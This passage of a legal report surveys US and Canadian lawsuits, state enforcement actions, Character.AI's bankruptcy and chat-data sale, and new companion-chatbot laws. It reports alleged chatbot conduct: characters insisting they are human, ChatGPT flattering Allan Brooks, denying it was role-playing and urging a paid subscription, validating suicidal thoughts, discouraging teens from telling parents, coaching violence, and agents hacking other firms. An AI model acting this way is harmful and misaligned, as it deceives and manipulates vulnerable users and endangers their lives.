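Conway signed her ruling on May 20, 2025, according to Moen, and the court's stamp on it is dated May 21. She let most of the case continue:

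| Issue | Defendants' argument | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The app is a service | It is a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it |
| Free speech | Users have a right to receive what the characters write | The company may argue this for its users, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech |
| Duty | The company had no special relationship with Sewell | Releasing an app with known risks created a foreseeable danger that the company could control |
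| Warning | Nothing showed that Garcia read warnings or supervised her son's use of technology | It was enough to allege that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the danger |
| Deception | Any deception didn't harm Sewell | The claim continues, because characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Google's role | Google didn't make or distribute the app | Google may be liable as a supplier of components and for knowingly assisting |
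| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct wasn't outrageous or aimed at Garcia | Dismissed |

### Where the product ends and the words begin

American courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products. For example, they have rejected product liability claims that blamed a video game for a stabbing. Conway relied instead on a Florida case in which someone hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft argued that its app had distracted the driver. That complaint was about the app rather than any idea in it. Garcia similarly complained that Character.AI didn't verify ages, gave users no way to report problems and didn't let them exclude indecent content.

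This distinction works well for an age check, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot writes. It works much less well for another of Garcia's complaints, that the company programmed characters to imitate people, with hesitations like "Uhm", because a chatbot's manner consists of its words. Sycophancy raises the same difficulty, since a model can flatter a user only through what it writes. A court could call sycophancy a defect, because it results from how the company trained the model, or expression, because users encounter it as text. Conway didn't have to choose, because some of Garcia's complaints were clearly about the app's design.

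### The free-speech defense

Character.AI's lawyers argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. They compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Judge Conway answered that the comparison wasn't enough because the company had to explain what the characters have in common with protected media. She said it also hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a Supreme Court case about social media whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI system.

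News reports made the ruling sound more final than it was, although *US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* (2025), an Associated Press story reprinted in The Star, adds "at least for now". Its headline also suggests that the company had claimed rights for its software. The company had instead relied on its users' right to receive speech, and Conway agreed that it could. She did not decide whether the chatbot's output was speech.

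Critics thought the judge should have gone further. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and points out that courts have dismissed similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. Because the case was in federal court, the company had no automatic right to appeal immediately when she refused to dismiss it.

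The critics make a good point that people who ask a chatbot about politics or religion have an interest in the answer, whoever or whatever composed it. A government that could freely censor chatbots could control much of what people read. But Character.AI would still have had to defend its app if Conway had ruled that the output was speech. A right to receive a character's messages doesn't obviously include a right to an app without age checks, and free-speech law has never protected every false statement made to sell a product.

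### How the Setzer case ended

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. Conway closed the case but allowed them to reopen it if the deal fell through. According to Moen, who read the docket, the plaintiffs filed a notice on October 15 dismissing the case "with prejudice", which means they can't bring it again. No major news outlet appears to have reported the dismissal.

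The agreement was part of a global settlement with many families. A California probate court approved it in July 2026, and a referee approved the individual settlements on October 11, the day before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Three other family lawsuits ended the same way that month. The court records don't disclose what Character.AI or Google paid.

Goldman, the law professor who wrote about the Walters case, had warned in 2025 that early victories might give plaintiffs "false hope" about such cases in the long run (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). The settlement doesn't show whether Goldman was right, because companies settle even weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and Character.AI was also short of money.

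### The Raine case

Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and asks for a jury trial. Edelson (2026), the family's law firm, calls it the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI.

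The family alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from another group representing the parents, adds that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions in his final hours.

The family alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). If true, this would be particularly useful for proving a design defect, because the family could point to a safer design that OpenAI had already built for another purpose. OpenAI could reply that cutting off a suicidal person might do harm, unlike refusing to reproduce a song lyric.

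OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that the full chat history showed that ChatGPT hadn't caused it. Insurance Journal (2025) lists its main points:

- ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.
- Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.
- He also told it that he had repeatedly asked people in his life for help and that they had ignored him.

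The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI even blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use. That part of the defense looks weak because makers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI knew that some users talked to ChatGPT about suicide.

The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that ChatGPT didn't simply encourage Adam, and they make it harder to argue that he didn't know where to get help. But they also suggest that OpenAI's system repeatedly detected his distress and still continued the conversation. A jury would need to see what followed each referral, because the number of referrals would matter very little if ChatGPT named a crisis line and then gave dangerous information in the next message.

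Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim either. In California a family has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death, not the only one. His history does make this harder to prove, because OpenAI can argue that he would have died anyway. The public can't yet judge who is right. OpenAI said that the chat excerpts in the complaint needed more context, but it gave the court that context under seal, according to the news report *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*.

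In November 2025, plaintiffs' lawyers asked California's courts to handle eight ChatGPT lawsuits together, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted it, extended it to 12 cases and paused all of them until a single judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Combining the cases prevents contradictory rulings and means the parties don't have to argue the same points in several courts. For the Raines, who had sued more than two months before most of the others, it probably meant a longer wait.

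By early December 2026, the families' case against OpenAI showed no public sign of a trial date or verdict. KQED's December 1 article *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### The later lawsuits

The suits that followed concern four main kinds of harm, and the families face different problems with each.

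The largest group of lawsuits concerns suicide and self-harm. On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven cases for six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In October, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleged that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had persuaded him that he couldn't live a good life.

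Other plaintiffs survived but say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Mariah Hill, who sued in October 2026, longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege months of manipulation that ended in psychosis, and both are recovering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). The father of a man who died by suicide has sued Google, alleging that Gemini fed his son's delusions.

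A third group of lawsuits concerns medical advice. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT planned how she should come off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Cause may be easier to prove in these cases because a doctor can testify about the effects of stopping a drug or delaying treatment.

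The fourth group of lawsuits concerns violence against other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state court case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her killing, and a federal case, which Soelberg's estate filed in December 2025, is about whether it contributed to his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge declined in April 2026 to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead, so OpenAI faces both.

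Seven lawsuits followed a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Edelson, which represents the victims, the shooter then opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged it didn't alert the police, and Altman apologized publicly. Further suits in September alleged that executives responsible for the company's public image had overruled safety staff who wanted to report the account. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

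In a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument would be much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where the company had already identified the danger.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days of the lawsuit, a San Francisco judge ruled that the account must stay blocked and that OpenAI must give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The judge issued the order as a temporary precaution and did not find that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

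### How many lawsuits there are

There is no official count of these lawsuits. In July 2026 OpenAI and its partner Microsoft faced about two dozen suits over suicide and other self-harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Lawyers filed four more injury suits on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and the epilepsy case was also filed that month. If the July figure left out the seven Tumbler Ridge cases, which are about harm to others, all these suits total about 36. The September suits and several single cases would bring the total to roughly 40.

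The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots cause harm. A few law firms have filed most of the suits, and these firms look for more clients once a case gets attention. Filings also lag behind events. Many suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI had retired from ChatGPT by the time some plaintiffs sued.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Statistics alone are unlikely to win one of these cases. In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, some courts ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk of the injury. The reason is a simple formula. If *R* is the risk for exposed people divided by the risk for similar people who weren't exposed, the share of injuries among the exposed that would not otherwise have happened is:

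(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

When exposure doubles the risk, *R* is 2 and the share is one half. When *R* is above 2, the exposure more likely than not caused any particular injury. If a chatbot raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, *R* would be 1.01 and the share would be about 1%. With as many users as ChatGPT has, that could still mean hundreds of deaths a year. But each family relying only on the statistics would lose, because they would show only about a 1% chance that the chatbot caused its relative's death.

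Families therefore need evidence about the individual, which usually means the chat logs. Adam Raine's logs cover months of conversations about suicide, but OpenAI can point to years of earlier suicidal thoughts. Mathias Habib had no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. That removes OpenAI's most obvious alternative explanation, although suicides without a visible cause also happened long before there were chatbots. His father describes only "a few conversations" over three months. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the sessions. This shows what Mathias and the chatbot discussed, but not that the discussion led to his death.

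Survivors can testify about what they believed and why, but their lawsuits may fail if they weren't physically injured. A federal court in New York dismissed claims that a platform was addictive, according to Mondaq, because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. A judge who followed the same rule could reject a lawsuit over delusions even if the logs clearly showed a chatbot encouraging them. Most of the ChatGPT cases are in California, and the ruling doesn't bind judges there.

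### Section 230

OpenAI also argues that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, blocks the Raines' claims. Conway did not list this among the main arguments in the Setzer case, so her ruling offers little guidance on it.

The defense fits a chatbot poorly because ChatGPT writes its own replies. OpenAI could argue that each reply depends on the user's prompts and on other people's text in the training data. But the same is true, to some degree, of almost any writer, and accepting that argument would turn a law about hosting into one that protects nearly everything a model produces.

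Social media companies have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection than chatbot companies do, and even they have lost on similar points. In November 2025 a California judge again refused to let them use Section 230 to stop claims that their platforms' design harms young people, and sent three cases to trial (Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, which National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes, may matter more. If a court accepts it, the families would lose their strict liability claims and would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

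### What settlements leave undecided

A settlement can be the best result for a family. It brings money sooner and removes the risk of losing. It also spares the parents a trial at which, judging by OpenAI's answer in the Raine case, the company's lawyers would publicly examine the child's illness and the parents' conduct. For Garcia and the other families, a trial might have ended with a verdict against a bankrupt company.

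The downsides of settling fall mostly on people outside the case. The settlement with Character.AI and Google did not resolve whether the app was defective or whether it contributed to any death. It also ended the Setzer case before a trial could make internal documents about the app's risks public. Other families can still cite Conway's ruling, but no other court has to follow it, and she expressly left the speech question for later.

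Settlements may also distort the law that does develop. A company has the most reason to settle when the evidence against it is strong, and to fight when it is weak. OpenAI took the Walters case to judgment and won, so the published decision favors the company. If companies keep settling the strongest cases against them, judges will mostly rule on weaker ones, and the precedents could make chatbots look legally safer than they are. The coordinated cases in San Francisco are harder to resolve entirely through settlements because there are dozens of them, new ones keep arriving, and at least one family has resisted having its case combined with the rest.

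## Consumer protection actions by attorneys general and the FTC

A state can sue a chatbot company for misleading the public about its product's safety without proving that the chatbot caused anyone's death. At least ten US states brought such suits against Character.AI or OpenAI between January and October 2026, and dozens more opened inquiries. By early December, no court appeared to have decided whether either company had broken a consumer protection law.

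### What a state has to prove

Every US state bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces a similar federal ban. These laws mostly predate chatbots but apply to them. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a comment by the privacy group EPIC, points out that "no law has an AI exemption".

The Florida Attorney General's (2026) complaint against OpenAI sets out the two main tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that its benefits don't outweigh and that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided.

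Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness, but a deception ruling may change little, because the company can rewrite its advertisements and leave the chatbot alone. A finding of unfairness could force changes to the chatbot itself, but the state would first have to show substantial injury, and would face much of the same difficulty with proof as the families do. Unlike the families, the state can point to harm across the whole public and doesn't have to explain any one death.

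States can ask a court to make a company change a practice, pay penalties and give up its profits from the practice. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation. A company that misled a million Floridians with twenty advertisements would owe at most $200,000 if the court counted advertisements, but up to $10 billion if it counted the people misled. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, so the states pose the greater financial threat.

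### From letters to lawsuits

Officials began by gathering information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' attention. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character.AI and other companies, demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warning of possible civil and criminal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). A similar group had sent a letter about Meta's rules four months earlier. Lawsuits began in January.

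| Date | Action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | FTC orders seven companies to supply information | No findings known |
| January 8, 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI and its founders | No ruling known; the company is bankrupt |
| April 21 | Florida announces a criminal investigation of OpenAI | No charges known |
| June 1 | Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman | In state court; no decision on the claims known |
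| June 12 | New York subpoenas OpenAI, amid an inquiry by 42 attorneys general | No outcome known |
| September | British Columbia sues OpenAI | No ruling known |
| October 14 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | No ruling known |
| October | FTC confirms subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation continuing |

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI was the first by a state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Utah had sued Snap earlier, but only partly over its chatbot. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI told parents and children that the service was safe and suitable for minors, although children could easily get around its age limits and filters. It also alleges that the company failed to disclose that its characters might assure a child that they were real. The complaint describes a girl who mentioned an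 intention to kill herself more than 50 times without anyone telling her parents.

The Bloomberg Law analysis calls the suit a template for other states and notes that Kentucky's outside law firm had helped lead the opioid litigation. The lawyers who wrote it defend companies in such cases, so they have some interest in making the threat sound serious. They were right in this case, though, as Florida sued OpenAI less than a month later, also with help from an outside firm.

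The June inquiry could matter more than any single complaint. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reports that New York demanded records on advertising, user retention, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. Such records can show what a company knew when it made a claim. Outsiders otherwise have to infer this from former employees and news reports. OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public four days earlier. It said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

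The eight states that sued on October 14 were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told it.

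These suits also cover more than what chatbots say to users. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes claims about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and Idaho warns of "civilizational collapse" in its complaint. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, fifteen states had already demanded answers from OpenAI about one such break-in, at the AI company Hugging Face in July. The wider claims may attract attention, but they could also distract from the more ordinary question of what OpenAI told parents.

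The states have reason to expect a large joint effort to succeed. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. The settlement resolved claims by nearly every state and included new child-safety measures. It is evidence of the pressure states can apply, but it doesn't show what the law requires of a chatbot.

The FTC moved from study to investigation at about the same time. In mid-October it confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News, the agency had begun its investigation that summer and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Unlike the 2025 orders, these subpoenas could lead to a case against the companies.

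### The Florida State University shooting

A mass shooting led Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, to open a criminal investigation into OpenAI as well. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. A student, Phoenix Ikner, is accused of the attack.

Uthmeier opened the investigation a year later, after prosecutors reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*. The Next Web reports that in those conversations the suspect asked for advice on weapons, ammunition, timing and places on campus. Florida's civil complaint, which draws partly on a lawsuit by one victim's widow, alleges that he asked how many people he would have to kill to become notorious, and that minutes before the shooting ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun.

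OpenAI argues in three suits brought on behalf of victims that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. That argument is strong for a single question, such as when a student union is busiest, which a stranger could ask innocently and whose answer is easy to find elsewhere. It is weaker when the same person also asks about weapons and the publicity that school shootings receive, because a person who heard the whole conversation would probably become alarmed.

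A criminal case would be harder to win than a civil one, because prosecutors would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt and normally show a guilty state of mind. They could use the logs to show what ChatGPT wrote, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew about the conversation. The Tumbler Ridge case looks more serious for the company in that respect, because OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account.

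### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's 83-page civil complaint has ten counts. It opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, which describes the product as "Built with safety in mind", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The state answers "Not so" in the complaint's first numbered paragraph.

Florida's lawsuit was the first by a state against OpenAI, but Kentucky had sued Character.AI almost five months earlier. Florida presents its suit as the first of its kind, a claim reflected in the ABA Journal title *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

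The complaint's count for deception lists five things that OpenAI allegedly conveyed or concealed:

| Alleged deception | Main evidence cited | Difficulty for Florida |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe, and safety is central to OpenAI's mission | Deaths, violence and tests with teenage personas | A mission is a vague thing to disprove |
| ChatGPT can handle complex tasks | Errors about news, law, tax and health | It can often do what the advertisements show |
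| ChatGPT has human qualities | Its use of "I", emotional language and flattery | The claim attacks the chatbot's own words |
| OpenAI tests its models adequately | Former employees' accounts of a rushed launch | "Adequate" has no fixed meaning |
| Silence about the dangers | Research on dependence, self-harm and weaker thinking | Some of the research covers other chatbots |

In a separate fraud count, Florida quotes OpenAI's most specific promise about children, that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To rebut it, the state cites the conversations alleged in the Raine lawsuit, tests in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice to supposed 13-year-olds, and the fact that parental controls do nothing until a family links its accounts. The last point is the strongest, because a protection that parents have to set up isn't on by default. OpenAI can reply that it applies other protections automatically.

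Florida weakens this part of its case by overstating it. The complaint says that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check "whatsoever", although OpenAI had been estimating users' ages since January 2026. The state also says that parents can't learn what their children discuss, then acknowledges two paragraphs later that linked accounts can produce alerts.

The advertising claims that have dates in the complaint's marketing section are from July 2025 or later, after both Adam Raine's death and the Florida State shooting, so they couldn't have misled anyone involved in either event. That would seriously weaken a family's lawsuit. It is less of a problem for Florida, which needs to show only that the advertisements were likely to mislead somebody.

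For its second claim, the state describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. It also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It contrasts these with a study that found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news, and with the examples of several lawyers whom courts fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

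This is probably the weakest of the five claims. ChatGPT can help a farmer with records even if it sometimes gets legal citations wrong, and courts usually treat lines like Altman's as ordinary sales talk. The product carries a warning about errors, though Florida objects that the advertisements don't mention them. That warning helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit.

The complaint's best example of false humanity concerns Allan Brooks, who came to believe during weeks of conversation that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. When Brooks asked whether it was role-playing, it said it wasn't. It also allegedly told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one immediately.

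That exchange looks much more like ordinary consumer fraud than the use of the word "I" does. A customer asked a direct question, got a false answer and paid money. Misleading advertisements are not protected speech, but these false statements came from the chatbot. The state would therefore face the question that Judge Conway left open in the Setzer case, whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

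The claim about testing could become the strongest if internal records support it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, cut months of testing to one week, and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. The company had also promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control advanced AI, but researchers said the team got 1% or 2%. Because that promise included a specific figure, a court can check whether OpenAI kept it, but it concerned long-term risks more than a teenager's use of ChatGPT.

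Most of this evidence is secondhand. Florida says it knows OpenAI's public statements directly and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". It relies heavily on news articles, other people's lawsuits and academic studies, some of which also cover companion chatbots. In one example, a chatbot welcomed a trip to the woods with a girl who said she was hearing voices, but the complaint never identifies the product.

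Another count borrows a standard from federal children's privacy law, which requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects data from a child under 13. To show that the company knew, the state relies partly on widespread reports that young children use ChatGPT. Logs in which particular children gave their ages would be much stronger evidence.

Florida added six counts that don't depend on its consumer protection law, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance. On these counts, it loses much of the advantage of suing as a state. To win damages for a defective product, Florida would have to show that the product caused injuries, the same question that has delayed the families' lawsuits.

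### OpenAI's response and the first ruling

OpenAI first disputed which court should hear the case. By July it was before a federal judge, Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida called the arguments for moving it to federal court "frivolous" and an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). The state had prepared for this dispute by stating in its complaint that it made no federal claims, even where it cited federal privacy law.

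In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for a temporary order. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by outsiders. This goes far beyond correcting an advertisement, and beyond what Uthmeier emphasized in June, when he said that OpenAI should pay and add parental controls, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. No decision on the request appears to be public.

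When the eight states sued, OpenAI defended itself more fully in public, saying that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. According to company figures in Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

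Those figures are good evidence that most teenagers use ChatGPT for ordinary things, but they provide little evidence about the few who are in danger. If 1% of teenage users spent five hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only three minutes to the daily average. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that 1% would be about a million people.

The Associated Press also notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. That timing wouldn't rule out penalties for earlier conduct, but it could make a court less willing to order changes, since OpenAI can argue that it has already made them. The states reply that the new version may be no safer, and tests by Common Sense Media give this argument some support.

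### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after Kentucky sued it. The company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, and its history mostly supports that claim.

Character.AI's founders and dozens of its employees left for Google in 2024, weeks before the first family sued, as Harrison Dupré recounts. A year later the company was still losing money, because running a chatbot for 20 million people is expensive and most of them paid nothing.

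Weak revenue looks like the main cause of the bankruptcy, but the lawsuits probably made things worse. They brought legal bills and settlements, and few investors would want to put new money into a company that states and bereaved families were suing. It would be a mistake to count the bankruptcy as a penalty that Kentucky or anyone else imposed.

### What bankruptcy does to the claims

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, so that creditors don't race one another for its assets. The law makes an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public, so Kentucky can generally keep seeking a court order and a ruling on penalties. But it can't collect any penalties outside the bankruptcy, and would have to share whatever is left with other creditors.

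A court order would also achieve much less, because a company that has sold its chatbot can no longer change it. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of most old claims. A state might have to start over with the buyer unless the terms of sale required it to keep the safeguards. The bankruptcy pause doesn't normally protect individuals, so Kentucky's claims against the two founders could outlast the company.

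This explains why the attorneys general wrote to the court about child safety only two days after the filing. Bot Mutiny points out that their notice only reserved the right to object to a sale.

### The sale of users' chats

The objection came in November, after the terms became known. Character.AI was offering its platform along with private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The package also included internet addresses, location-related data, and risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that some of the chats were with "therapist" characters and covered self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

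The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was incorporated one day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy. The proposed agreement neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited its use of the data.

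Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject these terms. They argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially chats that users wrote as minors, and any transfer of the platform without the safeguards the law requires. At the least, they wanted children's conversations and other sensitive data left out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that Character.AI had promised users it wouldn't sell their data. Under bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids a transfer, a judge can approve one only after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to examine it.

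Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wanted the court to go further and pause the sale. Jones argued that removing the chats wouldn't solve the problem if the AI models were derived from data the company had no right to collect, as they might have been. He also cited a test in which a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones acknowledged that a chatbot service loses value as its users leave and that creditors would bear the loss from a delay, but a buyer can't easily return a conversation once it has read or trained on it.

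The auction went ahead on December 1. Character.AI announced that the winning bid was over $32 million, more than three times the opening offer but about 3% of the company's value in 2023. If the judge approved the sale, the buyer would keep the service running and receive users' data, except minors' accounts and data.

Excluding minors' accounts met one of the states' main demands. The original terms had included those accounts, so the states' objection very likely contributed to the change. The exclusion may still miss many chats that children wrote, because a user who talked to a character at 15 and has since turned 18 could now count as an adult, as could a child who signed up with a false birth date.

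## New laws on companion chatbots

Attorneys general have mostly had to apply laws that predate chatbots, but legislators can write new ones without waiting for a court to decide whether a chatbot caused a death. By early December 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, but Congress had not.

### How a death in Florida led to a law in California

State senator Steve Padilla proposed California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) and organized support for it himself, work that outside groups often do as sponsors of California bills. In a statement that a California Legislature analysis reproduced in April 2025, he wrote that the death of a teenager in Florida had shown how dangerous companion chatbots could be for children. He was referring to Sewell Setzer III.

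Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, testified for SB 243 on April 8 and July 8, according to CalMatters' *Megan Garcia*, and for a stricter bill, AB 1064, on April 29. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26. The next day, Senator Steve Padilla's office (2025) sent legislators a letter citing both boys' stories in support of SB 243. In September, Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew, testified before a US Senate subcommittee, along with a Texas mother who blamed Character.AI for harm to her son.

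No court had decided whether a chatbot caused any of this harm, but politicians often leave that out. In a 2026 press release, *A Victory for Children*, Senator Steve Padilla's office wrote that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", which his parents allege and OpenAI disputes. Legislators can reasonably act on less evidence than a court needs, since a new law restricts future conduct without holding anyone responsible for a past death. But a simplified account of a case can lead them to a remedy that wouldn't have helped.

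### What the legislature cut

SB 243 lost several of its stronger provisions before it passed, most of them in amendments dated September 4, 2025. The table compares the version a California legislative committee considered in July with the final law.

| July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|
| Tells all users at the start, and every three hours, that the chatbot is artificial | Requires a notice only if the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person; three-hour reminders only for known minors |
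| Limits unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more | No such limits |
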